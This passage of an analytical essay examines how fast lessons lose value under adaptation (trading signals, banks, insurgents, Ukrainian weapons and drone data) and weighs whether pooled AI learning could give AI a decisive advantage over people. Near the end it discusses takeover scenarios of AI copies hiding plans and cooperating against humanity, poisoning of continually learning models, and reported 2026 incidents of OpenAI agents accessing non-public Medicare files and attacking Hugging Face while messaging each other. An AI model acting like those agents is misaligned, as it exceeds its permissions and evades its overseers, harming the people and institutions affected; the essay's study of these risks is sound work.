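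The strategy became less profitable over time. The table gives its annual Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by how much returns vary. The standard errors are rough estimates based on the length of each period.

| Period | Sharpe ratio | Approximate standard error | Was ChatGPT public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 | 2.0 | No |
| 2022 | 3.68 | 1.0 | Only from 30 November |
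| 2023 | 2.33 | 1.0 | Yes |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 | 1.5 | Yes |

Lopez-Lira and Tang expected this decline, because investors who use language models should push news into prices faster. They call the evidence "suggestive", but it is weaker than it looks from the sequence of numbers. More than half of the total fall came between late 2021 and 2022, and ChatGPT was not public for nearly all of that time, so its users cannot have caused most of that drop, although some firms may already have had other language models. The later fall, from 3.68 to 1.22, fits the explanation better but is small enough to be chance.

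How much pooling helps also depends on the type of skill. Lopez-Lira and Tang compared GPT-4 with models that learned from actual share returns over the previous six months. Those models did well on overnight news, with a Sharpe ratio of 2.53 from about 106,000 observations. On news published during trading hours, they had only about 26,000 observations and their ratio was 1.71, compared with 2.63 for GPT-4. A model that depends on recent examples would gain from a larger pool of them, whereas GPT-4 relied on a general ability to understand news. But other traders can easily match that ability because anyone can pay for the same model.

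*AlphaAgent* (2025) found that several standard trading signals lost nearly all their predictive value in China over five years. On the CSI 500, an index of medium-sized Chinese companies, the correlation between the signals' predictions and later returns fell from between 0.022 and 0.036 to about zero. Signals that a language model had devised for the study held steady at about 0.02. *AlphaAgent* attributes the difference largely to crowding, meaning that too many investors traded on the old signals, but did not measure how many did. The new signals may have lasted because other investors were not using them, so the study does not show whether they would keep their value once they became popular.

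*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) argues that crowding will get worse because trading models with similar designs and training data will find the same patterns. It expects a signal to lose half its value in less than 18 months once AI trading is common, down from five to seven years in the early-adopter stage. These figures come from a theoretical framework, not from measurements.

### Banks that learned from competition

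Traders wear out a lesson mainly by copying it. A company's competitors can also respond by getting better at something else, and Barnett and Hansen (1996), in *The Red Queen in organizational evolution*, describe how this can turn into a loop:

1. A company that faces competition looks for ways to improve.
2. If it finds one, it becomes a stronger competitor.
3. Its rivals now do worse, so they look for improvements too.
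4. Their improvements put the first company under pressure, and the process starts again.

The name comes from Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who must keep running to stay in the same place. Suppose two banks each improve their service by one point a year in response to the other. After ten years, both are ten points ahead of a bank that faced no competition and did not improve, and that bank will be at a disadvantage if it later has to compete with them. But the gap between the two rivals has not changed, so someone who looked only at that gap would wrongly conclude that neither had learned anything.

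Barnett and Hansen predicted that recent experience of competition would help a bank survive, while experience from the distant past would make it more likely to fail. Failure rates among Illinois banks supported both predictions.

The harmful effect of old experience is called a competency trap. A bank that did well against one set of rivals has hired people, written procedures and promoted managers to compete with them. When the rivals change, it keeps doing what it became good at. In the earlier calculations on drift, a learner could deal with old data by choosing a shorter window, but a bank cannot discard its history so easily, because much of what it has learned is built into its staff and procedures.

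A pool of AI copies would have an advantage here if its developer could retrain it from scratch or give old data less weight. It would lose some of that advantage if other systems depended on its habits, or if nobody knew which of its lessons were old.

Barnett and Hansen also predicted that having to adapt to many different groups of rivals would harm organisations. A bank meets new groups of rivals over many years and may have to undo an adjustment to one group when the next arrives. This may explain why their prediction seems to conflict with the Core War experiment, where programs became more broadly capable by training against a growing set of opponents, all of which they faced at once.

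The main weakness of the bank study is that survival is only indirect evidence of learning. Competition removes weak banks, so the survivors may be stronger on average even if none of them learned anything. Banks with a long history of competition are also older, and may fail for other reasons related to age. Statistical controls can reduce these problems but cannot show what a manager learned from a rival. The study also does not report how long rivals took to respond, or compare banks that shared lessons with banks that kept them private.

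### Intervals between fatal attacks

Physicists and military analysts have applied the Red Queen idea to war. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, studied the days on which insurgents killed at least one member of the coalition forces in Afghanistan or Iraq. The records of deaths began in 2001 for Afghanistan and 2003 for Iraq, and both ended in the summer of 2010. For each province, they fitted the intervals between successive fatal days to this formula:

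τₙ = τ₁n^(−b)

Here τₙ is the number of days between the nth fatal day and the next, so τ₁ is the interval between the first two. The exponent b determines how quickly the intervals change. Researchers have long used the same formula for practice in factories and operating theatres, where a task tends to take less time with each repetition.

In war, the other side is also trying to make the task harder. Johnson and colleagues imagine that insurgents have a lead over the military that grows when the insurgents find a better method and shrinks when the military counters it. They assume that fatal days become more frequent in proportion to this lead. The table shows what different exponents would mean if the first interval were 100 days.

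| Exponent b | Interpretation | Interval before the 16th later fatal day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The military does not counter the insurgents' advances | 6 days |
| 0.5 | Gains and setbacks follow each other at random | 25 days |
| 0 | The military cancels each advance | 100 days |
| −0.5 | The military is pulling ahead | 400 days |

In the Afghan provinces, the exponents were widely scattered around 0.5, and a few exceeded 1. The early pattern in Iraq was similar, but the intervals began to lengthen around the time of the American troop surge. Johnson and colleagues interpret this as the military getting ahead, but better tactics may not have been the only reason, since the surge also brought more troops.

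In the model, an exponent of 0.5 is what results if a coin toss decides who gains at each step, so it does not mean that the insurgents were learning faster. Half of the provinces would then drift in the insurgents' favour and half in the military's. Provinces where the military was ahead would have very few fatal days, and Johnson and colleagues could not fit a curve to about half of the provinces because they had too few. The remaining provinces could therefore show shrinking intervals between fatal days even if neither side was learning. This is the same problem as with the lucky predictors of share returns, because researchers can study only the cases in which something happened.

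Johnson and colleagues found a further pattern that would be important for pooling if it held up. In provinces where the first two fatal days were far apart, the intervals later shrank more quickly. The relation was close to a straight line:

b = 0.91 log₁₀ τ₁ − 1.25

Insurgents in different provinces may have faced the same opponent and copied successful tactics from one another, which would be a slow, informal kind of pooled learning. A simulation in which the contests in different provinces influenced each other produced a similar pattern.

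But the two formulas imply that every province would have an interval of about 24 days by about the 12th or 13th later fatal day, whatever interval it started with. A fitted line that starts higher has to fall more steeply to pass through the same middle point. Part of the relation may therefore come from how Johnson and colleagues fitted the curves, rather than from copying between provinces.

The formula can be used for forecasting even if the explanation is wrong. Johnson and colleagues predicted the later fatal days in a province from its first interval and the pattern in other provinces, and they report that even the worst predictions had the right order of magnitude. In the version published in *Science*, they extended the approach to terrorist groups around the world. A researcher's blog post, *Predicting insurgent attacks with power laws, oh my*, dismisses most of this as curve fitting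 and quotes the paper's statement that the theory needs no knowledge of how either side adapts. This is a fair objection to using the exponent as a measure of learning, because a change in the number of patrols, recruits or explosives could also alter the intervals, and the formula does not distinguish between these causes.

### Guided shells and drones in Ukraine

The American Excalibur is an artillery shell that steers itself using GPS. Russian forces in Ukraine learned to jam the satellite signals it depends on, and analysts have linked a fall in the shell's performance to this jamming.

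Patt (2024) reported the steepest decline. In *Too Critical to Fail*, written testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, he said that 70% of the shells hit their targets at first, but only 6% did after six weeks. He credited the figures to Jack Watling of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research organisation. Defense One (2024) quoted Patt giving the same percentages but saying that the fall took "a few months".

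Reports by the Ukrainian military describe a similar fall. The Japan Times (2024) carried a New York Times article about two confidential reports, which found that Excalibur and another American guided weapon performed well until Russian forces adapted. Two artillery commanders said the Ukrainian military then stopped using them. Global Conflict Hub (2024), a blog summarising the Washington Post's coverage, put the hit rate at more than 50% in early 2023 and below 10% several months later. Kyiv Post gave a worst case of one hit in 19 shells, or about 5%.

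The accounts agree that the weapon lost most of its accuracy within months, but jamming may not explain all of the loss. Gun crews fired fewer shells later in the study period, so the final hit rate may be imprecise. The Washington Post article, reprinted in the Sun Journal, adds that guided shells from other countries also became less effective. Some of those shells did not use GPS, and nobody knew why their performance had declined.

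Once Excalibur shells were in use, the Russians could see their precise hits, work out how they found their targets and test jammers against later shells. Attackers who use a secret software flaw often leave much less evidence.

Patt also said that a new weapon works at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. He said that Ukrainian forces have to reprogram or replace a radio after about three months, though Defense One quotes him as saying three weeks. These estimates are an expert's summaries of battlefield experience, and he cited no published data for them in his testimony. The fourfold difference between the radio figures is a reason to use all these estimates only as orders of magnitude.

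Even so, they show how much the speed of updating could matter. Suppose a drone works well for two weeks after each update, until a countermeasure appears, and then hardly works until the next update. If that update arrives one week after the countermeasure, the drone works well two-thirds of the time. If it takes six weeks, the drone works well only a quarter of the time.

Patt reported a difference of about this size between units. Ukrainian units with their own programmers achieved about 50% efficiency with their drones, while units that waited for companies to make changes struggled to reach 20%. He did not define efficiency in the testimony. The units with programmers may also have had better pilots or more money, so faster updates may not explain the whole difference. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes a Foreign Affairs article claiming that Ukrainian products can go from prototype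 to the front within weeks. That is fast for a weapons industry, but not much faster than the countermeasures in Patt's account.

Local programmers can respond quickly to the jamming their own unit meets, but each unit may have to rediscover what another has already learned. Bob Tollast, a researcher at RUSI, described this drawback in RUSI's *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine’s drone warriors* (2025). Ukraine's small, semi-independent drone units were very effective while Russia had no advanced drone operation of its own. Russia then worked hard to absorb what Ukraine had learned, and built a highly organised unit called Rubikon. Tollast argued that Ukraine now needs a clear central plan to counter it.

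Tollast's account is the best indication in these cases that organised learning can beat scattered learning. It also shows that an opponent can learn from lessons shared within a group it does not belong to. But the account is one analyst's judgement. Rubikon and the Ukrainian units differed in other ways besides how they shared lessons, and Tollast gave no measure of how much sharing contributed.

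### Pooling battlefield data to train AI

In 2026, Ukraine began to pool its battlefield records for AI training on a much larger scale. In January, the new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a system through which allies could train software on Ukrainian combat data (The Decoder, *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*). Ukrainian defence companies train and test their algorithms on military data in the Dataroom, a secure online environment built with the American software company Palantir (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). More than 100 of these companies had access by 11 June (EconoTimes, 2026, *Ukraine Gives Vetted Defense Developers Battlefield Data Through Palantir Software*).

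In March, Fedorov opened a platform for training AI models to allies. The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* reports that the platform offers constantly updated data, including millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence would train AI models for drones on 500,000 hours of footage from the war.

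In September, Britain gained access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform. Livingstone (2026), in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, reports that it holds more than five million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, infantry, drones and other targets, mainly from the system Ukrainian forces use to follow the battle. British officials invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. The companies work inside a secure system and cannot download the data.

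Ukraine's defence ministry also removes identifying details and delays releasing the data, to protect soldiers who are still fighting. Earlier calculations showed that extra copies cannot reduce the error from this kind of delay. How much the delay matters depends on the lesson. If a new weapon is most effective for two weeks, a month-old record of the jamming against it may be useless. A tank looks much the same after a month, although its crew can cover it with nets or add a metal cage.

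The data are therefore better suited to teaching a drone to recognise what it sees than to predicting the enemy's next tactic. Recognition could also make Russian jamming less useful. Jammers cut the link between a drone and its pilot or block satellite navigation, and a drone that can find its own way and identify its target doesn't need the link or the satellites. British officials asked companies for technology that keeps working when jammed. Russia could still respond with decoys, smoke or guns.

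So far, these reports show that the pools exist and how large they are. They include no battlefield results, such as drone hit rates before and after the software was trained on the shared data. They also don't include the most useful figure, which would be how soon a model's accuracy falls once Ukraine stops adding new footage.

### Comparing the adaptation lags

The table lists how long the lessons lasted and the main limitation of each case as evidence. Only some of these times are strictly adaptation lags, because several studies measured a decline without showing when an opponent first responded.

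| Case | Time | What changed | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published share predictors (McLean and Pontiff) | Little further decline for two years after publication, then more | Returns fell by 58% in total | Luck in the original studies |
| GPT-4 headline signal (Lopez-Lira and Tang) | About two and a half years | Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 to 1.22 | Chance and market conditions |
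| Standard Chinese signals (*AlphaAgent*) | Five years | Predictive power fell to about zero | Changes in the market |
| Illinois banks (Barnett and Hansen) | No lag measured | Recent competition helped survival and old competition harmed it | Failure of weaker banks, effects of age |
| Insurgent attacks (Johnson and colleagues) | Counted in fatal days, not in time | Intervals shrank, with exponents scattered around 0.5 | Omission of quiet provinces, changes in troops or recruits |
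| Excalibur shells (Patt) | Six weeks, or several months in other accounts | Hit rate fell from 70% to 6% | Few shells fired later, other causes of missed shots |
| Military radios (Patt, Defense One) | Three weeks or three months | Forces had to reprogram or replace them | Expert estimate without published data |
| New weapons in Ukraine (Patt) | About two weeks | Performance passed its peak | Expert estimate without published data |

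The times range from about two weeks to several years. An army under fire has a strong reason to respond at once, and it can often see what is hurting it. Investors on the losing side of a published predictor may never notice losing a few tenths of a percent a month, and other traders must read the research, believe it and find the money before they can act on it. Malware falls between the two, since the conventional detector's performance in the earlier experiment declined noticeably within a year.

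A pool that updates once a month would therefore be fast enough for most of the financial lessons but too slow for a new weapon in Ukraine. The type of contest would matter much more than the number of copies. The two-week figure does not apply to everything an army learns, because skills such as maintaining vehicles or treating wounds do not depend on the enemy's latest jammer.

None of these cases isolates the effect of pooling. The financial studies, the bank study and the Excalibur reports show lessons losing value at least partly because they aged. McLean and Pontiff come closest to identifying a cause, because they compare returns before and after a lesson became public, but publication shared the lesson with the whole market. The comparison of Ukrainian drone units is about the speed of updates. The accounts of insurgents copying each other and of Russia organising drone warfare centrally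 are interpretations of events that also had other causes.

Ukraine's data platforms could support a better test. Companies gained access at different times, so researchers could compare drones from companies already using the shared data with drones from companies still waiting, on the same part of the front and in the same weeks. If the Ukrainian military chose at random which companies to admit first, differences in skill and money would tend to cancel out. Researchers could also follow both groups for several months after each update to see whether the advantage of the shared data lasted longer than the two weeks Patt estimates for a new weapon.

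## Whether collective learning gives AI a strategic advantage

The argument that pooled learning will put AI ahead of its human rivals has four steps:

1. Many copies of an AI system gather more experience than any person or organisation could.
2. Merging that experience is cheap and fast, so every copy soon acts on all of it.
3. The merged policy therefore improves faster than rivals can improve or respond.
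4. A large enough lead becomes decisive.

Step 3 is where adaptation matters most, since some lessons lasted only about two weeks in war and others several years in financial markets.

### Who makes the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early account of the first two steps in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). An extract in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* lists ten advantages he expects machines to have, three of which concern copies. Software can be copied quickly and exactly, whereas a child is born without anything its parents learned. Copies with a common goal would avoid the disagreements that slow human groups. A billion copies could also synchronise their databases periodically, so that each knew whatever any of them had learned in the past hour. Bostrom adds that this requires a standard format for storing memories, so it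 would not work between every pair of machine intelligences.

Each new person has to learn the same lessons from scratch. Zvi points out in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency, and that employees in many jobs earn their employer nothing for years.

Bostrom calls the lead in step 4 a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for complete world domination. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. He assumes that training the first human-level AI will take far more computing power than running it. On the estimates he uses, the computing power used to create it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces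 and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and multiply further.

Karnofsky argues that if these AIs cooperated against humanity, they could win without being smarter than people. His argument depends on their numbers and coordination, so it would hold even if pooled lessons quickly lost their value. But several hundred million copies of one system would also share its blind spots, as the copies of KataGo did.

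The latest version comes from Patel, the podcast host, who published his predictions about continual learning in August 2026. He expects developers to update their main model every day from millions of working sessions. The developer with the best model would attract more users with harder work, and their feedback would improve the model further. Keeping a model private would mean losing that feedback. Patel notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public in June, and that under continual learning the company would have missed four months of experience. Customers would also find it harder to leave, because replacing a model that had learned about their business would be like dismissing an employee with months of context.

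Eight months earlier, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel did not expect runaway gains for whoever solved continual learning first. He thought other developers would see how it worked and soon copy it, since earlier advantages of this kind had done little to weaken competition. The two positions are compatible if rivals can copy the technique but not the experience.

Drift limits how much that experience helps. Under the cube-root formula for drifting conditions, a developer with four times as many copies in use as its rival would have about 37% less error. If the best window is one month, a rival that catches up in daily use will have equally good data a month later, because the leader's earlier experience will no longer count. The leader would therefore have to stay ahead in use, although habit and switching costs might help it do so. Patel's prediction also concerns profit margins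 and market share, which fall far short of world domination.

None of this will happen until developers solve continual learning, and forecasts differ on when they will. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026, much sooner than Patel had expected.

### What might slow the pool down

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), doubt that an AI could win by planning better than everyone else, or playing "3-dimensional chess". One of their reasons is that the future is very hard to predict.

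If each step of a 20-step plan goes as predicted 95% of the time, the whole plan goes as predicted only 36% of the time. Halving the rate of surprises would allow a 40-step plan with the same chance of going as predicted. But if surprises fall in proportion to the learner's error under drift, halving them takes eight times as many copies. Some surprises also come from decisions that other people have not made yet, and learning from past experience cannot remove those. If they upset 2% of steps, no learner can expect a 40-step plan to go as predicted more than about 45% of the time.

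The best reply to the objection about planning is that a fast learner does not need a long plan, because it can take one step, see what happened and plan again. Karnofsky's copies would not need to plan better than people either, since they would rely on their numbers and resources. The reply is good, but it makes the argument depend even more on how quickly the pool can revise its policy compared with everyone else.

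The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a different doubt in 2025. They predict that organisations will continue to adopt AI slowly for tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. If hospitals, courts or power stations don't use AI, its copies can't gain experience there, so step 1 would fail in some of the places where an advantage would matter most.

AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes this prediction and offers the chatbot Grok as a counterexample. After a major website released an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and produced hours of abusive posts. The company withdrew it briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions. This shows that a company and its users can be careless with a chatbot, but it is weak evidence about hospitals. Ukraine's decision to share combat data with companies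 is a better counterexample, because mistakes in war are serious and the war apparently pushed the government to move faster.

Patel answers in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that companies are slow to adopt AI mainly because it cannot yet do the work. An AI worker that could do it would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read a company's messages and documents in minutes. In August he added that developers might subsidise customers who let the model learn from their sessions, and refuse their best models to those who don't. These points make slow adoption less certain in ordinary business, but they would not remove a legal requirement for a human doctor or judge.

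The most fundamental objection comes from Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026), which argues that a system cannot become good at most tasks without practising them, and that the records needed for practice mostly don't exist. The internet contains a great deal of code, but for other kinds of work it contains mainly descriptions. A model that has read every biography of a president, for example, has not practised winning an election. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

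Reed thinks simulation would not fill the gap, because an AI in a data centre could not tell whether it was improving at a task it had never seen done. Even in programming, he notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known test. And some information does not exist until people make a choice, such as which of two products to buy. He gives the example of a 12-hour board game that he spends weeks preparing for, only for the other players to make his plan worthless, usually by about the fifth minute.

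He therefore expects superintelligence to require slow, serial contact with the real world, in which each result must arrive before the next attempt can use it. He also rejects the idea that a secluded AI could first invent a perfect method of continual learning and then learn everything else as it leaves seclusion, because it would need realistic problems on which to compare learning methods.

Much of this supports pooling. Reed's objection applies to an AI improving in isolation, and a pool of deployed copies would get the practice he says is missing. A commenter under *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* adds that pooling could make up for inefficient learning. If a skill takes an AI 1,000 times as much data as a person, but 10,000 copies collect the data, the group learns it ten times as fast as one person would. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented on Patel's 2025 essay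 that developers would soon use about 10²⁷ operations to train one model, compared with perhaps 3 × 10²³ in a human lifetime. If an AI could learn from each experience as efficiently as a person, that would be enough computing for about 3,300 lifetimes of learning. He cautioned that such learning might require far more computing per lesson, which would slow progress.

The replies don't remove the wait for results. A million copies that each make a five-year loan will get a million results, but most will take five years to arrive. *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times the normal speed would find it ten times as fast, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little sooner than one.

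Higher speed has the same limit. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei describes millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed, but acknowledges that the physical world might slow them down. Suppose a human team spends 10 days thinking about each attempt and 20 days waiting for the result. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast still needs 20.1 days, so it is only about 1.5 times as fast as the team. If an opponent changes tactics every 15 days, both would learn about tactics the opponent had already dropped.

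### What "faster than rivals can" depends on

Whether a pool learns faster than its rivals can respond depends on what the lesson is about, which side starts adapting first, how easily rivals can see the lesson being used, whether the contest repeats, and whether rivals also pool their learning and use AI.

A lesson about nature stays true however rivals respond. If copies in thousands of laboratories learn which alloy resists heat, competitors cannot change how the metal behaves. The supply of such lessons may be very large. Patel expects diminishing returns from extra copies, but a reader argues in a comment published by Dwarkesh Podcast that even the billionth copy would encounter something important in research and physical work. Lessons about an opponent's habits, however, can stop being true. If every copy fully observes the same unpredictable losses, pooling does not improve the worst-case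 guarantee.

The adaptation lag matters only for lessons that rivals can counter by changing or match by catching up. Organisations are usually slow to react, but *Superintelligence 5* identifies an exception. When somebody steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react at once because the company worked out its procedures months or years earlier. An institution's lag is therefore long only for attacks it has not prepared for.

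An incident in 2026 gives a rough idea of how long organisations take to respond when AI agents surprise them. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

The reaction to an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was quicker. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and it acted to contain them. METR (August 2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that agents had exchanged messages during the attack.

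A pool that merged its lessons every hour, as in Bostrom's example, could have updated itself about 2,000 times in 84 days, and about 200 times in the nine days between the start of the July attack and OpenAI's finding. But these dates measure only how long the institutions took. They do not show that later copies learned anything from either incident, and they leave out incidents nobody has noticed.

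Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, but in June even the agent's developer took weeks to find out what it had done. Visibility probably explains part of the difference, though two incidents are too few to be sure.

It also creates a difficulty for Karnofsky's scenario. He imagines AIs that behave well for a long time and then act together when they are strong enough, much as people can move quickly from peace to revolution. Even if there were warning signs, people might not act on them soon enough. But copies that hide their plans cannot practise them on real opponents or pool the results. They would have to rely on skills from ordinary work, such as negotiation or programming. The Go attackers avoided this problem by practising on a private copy of KataGo, but AIs would have no such copy of a government to practise on.

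Opponents can also exploit the pool's openness. Patel asks how a developer could stop users from planting malicious behaviour in a model that learns from all of them. A deception that would mislead only one bank clerk could change every copy of a pooled system, unless the developer checks what the system learns. Careful checks would add to the pool's lag.

Staleness matters less if one move settles the contest, because the loser never gets to respond. The usual example is the short period when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* recalls that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, before it could build nuclear weapons, and argues that superintelligence would give the same kind of advantage. In the online discussion of *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), one reader thought an early attack could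 have won the United States control of the world. But another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it.

Pooling also helps least in a contest that happens only once. The commenter who defended the large pool under *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* made an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 wars to practise. The copies would have to learn enough beforehand from simulations, history and smaller conflicts, and Reed gives good reasons to doubt the simulations.

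In the discussion that KatjaGrace opened, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, considered how large a lead would have to be. A team with a budget of a billion dollars that became 10,000 times as productive would have the equivalent of ten trillion dollars, which he called a modest fraction of the world's output. With a thousandfold increase, the team would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. He also thought a dominant company was much more likely to have its assets seized than to seize everyone else's. He thought a decisive advantage would require a very fast change that surprised most of the world, and he doubted that the world would still be unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible.

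A pool gains less as its rivals pool more of their own learning. In the rock-paper-scissors calculation, 100 pooled copies made money against isolated opponents and lost it against opponents who compared results. Rivals with their own AI could shorten their lag in the same way as the pool. Karnofsky replies on Cold Takes that such a balance of power gives no protection if the AIs on all sides prefer to cooperate with each other against people. That is true, but he assumes this preference from the start, and pooled learning does not create it. Bostrom's argument that coordination would be easy applies to identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal. Patel expects AI systems to diverge as they learn from different experience, which would make it harder for them to cooperate or exchange memories.

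### An insurer and a group of fraudsters

Two invented cases show how the conditions combine. In one, an AI insurer competes with traditional companies to sell home insurance. In the other, criminals use many copies of an AI to defraud banks.

| Condition | AI insurer | AI fraudsters |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the lesson | Which houses are likely to suffer damage | Which payments the banks fail to check |
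| Shorter lag | The insurer, since its rivals revise prices once a year | The banks, if they can change a check within a day |
| Visibility in use | Rivals see the prices but not the reasons | Each success leaves a victim who may report it |
| Repeated or settled at once | Repeated | Repeated |
| Rivals' pooling and AI | None | Banks share reports and use AI to search them |

Suppose that, of 10,000 houses, half cost an insurer $800 each a year in claims and half cost $1,200. The traditional companies cannot tell them apart and charge everyone $1,000. The AI insurer pools inspections and claims from many regions and learns to identify the safer half. It offers those owners cover for $900, and they all accept.

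The AI insurer now earns $100 on each of 5,000 houses, or $500,000 a year. The traditional companies keep the other 5,000 and lose $200 on each, or $1 million a year. Raising their price to $1,200 stops the losses, but they can't win back the safer customers without learning which houses are safe. Their price increase doesn't make what the AI learned about the houses false, so the AI insurer keeps its advantage.

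Competition can still remove the profit. If the other companies buy similar software, they will bid the price of insuring safe houses down towards $800, even though everything the AI learned about those houses is still true. A legislature could also forbid insurers to use some of the information. The lead could ruin a slow company, but it would give the insurer power only over the price of insurance.

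The fraudsters are in a weaker position. Suppose each copy succeeds once every ten days, and the banks recognise the pattern after 50 reports. For simplicity, every victim reports the loss at once.

| | 10 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the banks have 50 reports | 50 days | 1.2 hours |
| Total thefts if the banks then need one day to respond | 51 | 1,050 |
| Thefts per copy | 5.1 | 0.1 |
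| Total thefts if the banks then need 30 days to respond | 80 | 30,050 |
| Thefts per copy | 8 | 3 |

If the banks respond quickly, a thousand times as many copies steal only about 21 times as much, because they use up the value of what they learned in little more than a day. The larger pool would help the criminals much more if the banks recognised the pattern but needed a month of meetings and software changes to act on it.

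The fraudsters will also look for another weakness. If that takes them 20 days each time and the banks respond in one day, they can steal on about one day in 21. If the banks need 30 days to respond, the fraudsters can steal about 60% of the time. If the fraudsters cut their search to one day by pooling what they learn, they could steal half the time even from banks that respond in one day. The banks therefore keep their advantage only while finding a new weakness takes much longer than closing it. Attack did take more computing than defence in the Go experiments, but a bank, unlike the Go defender, has nothing to learn from until the fraudsters have used the weakness on a first victim.
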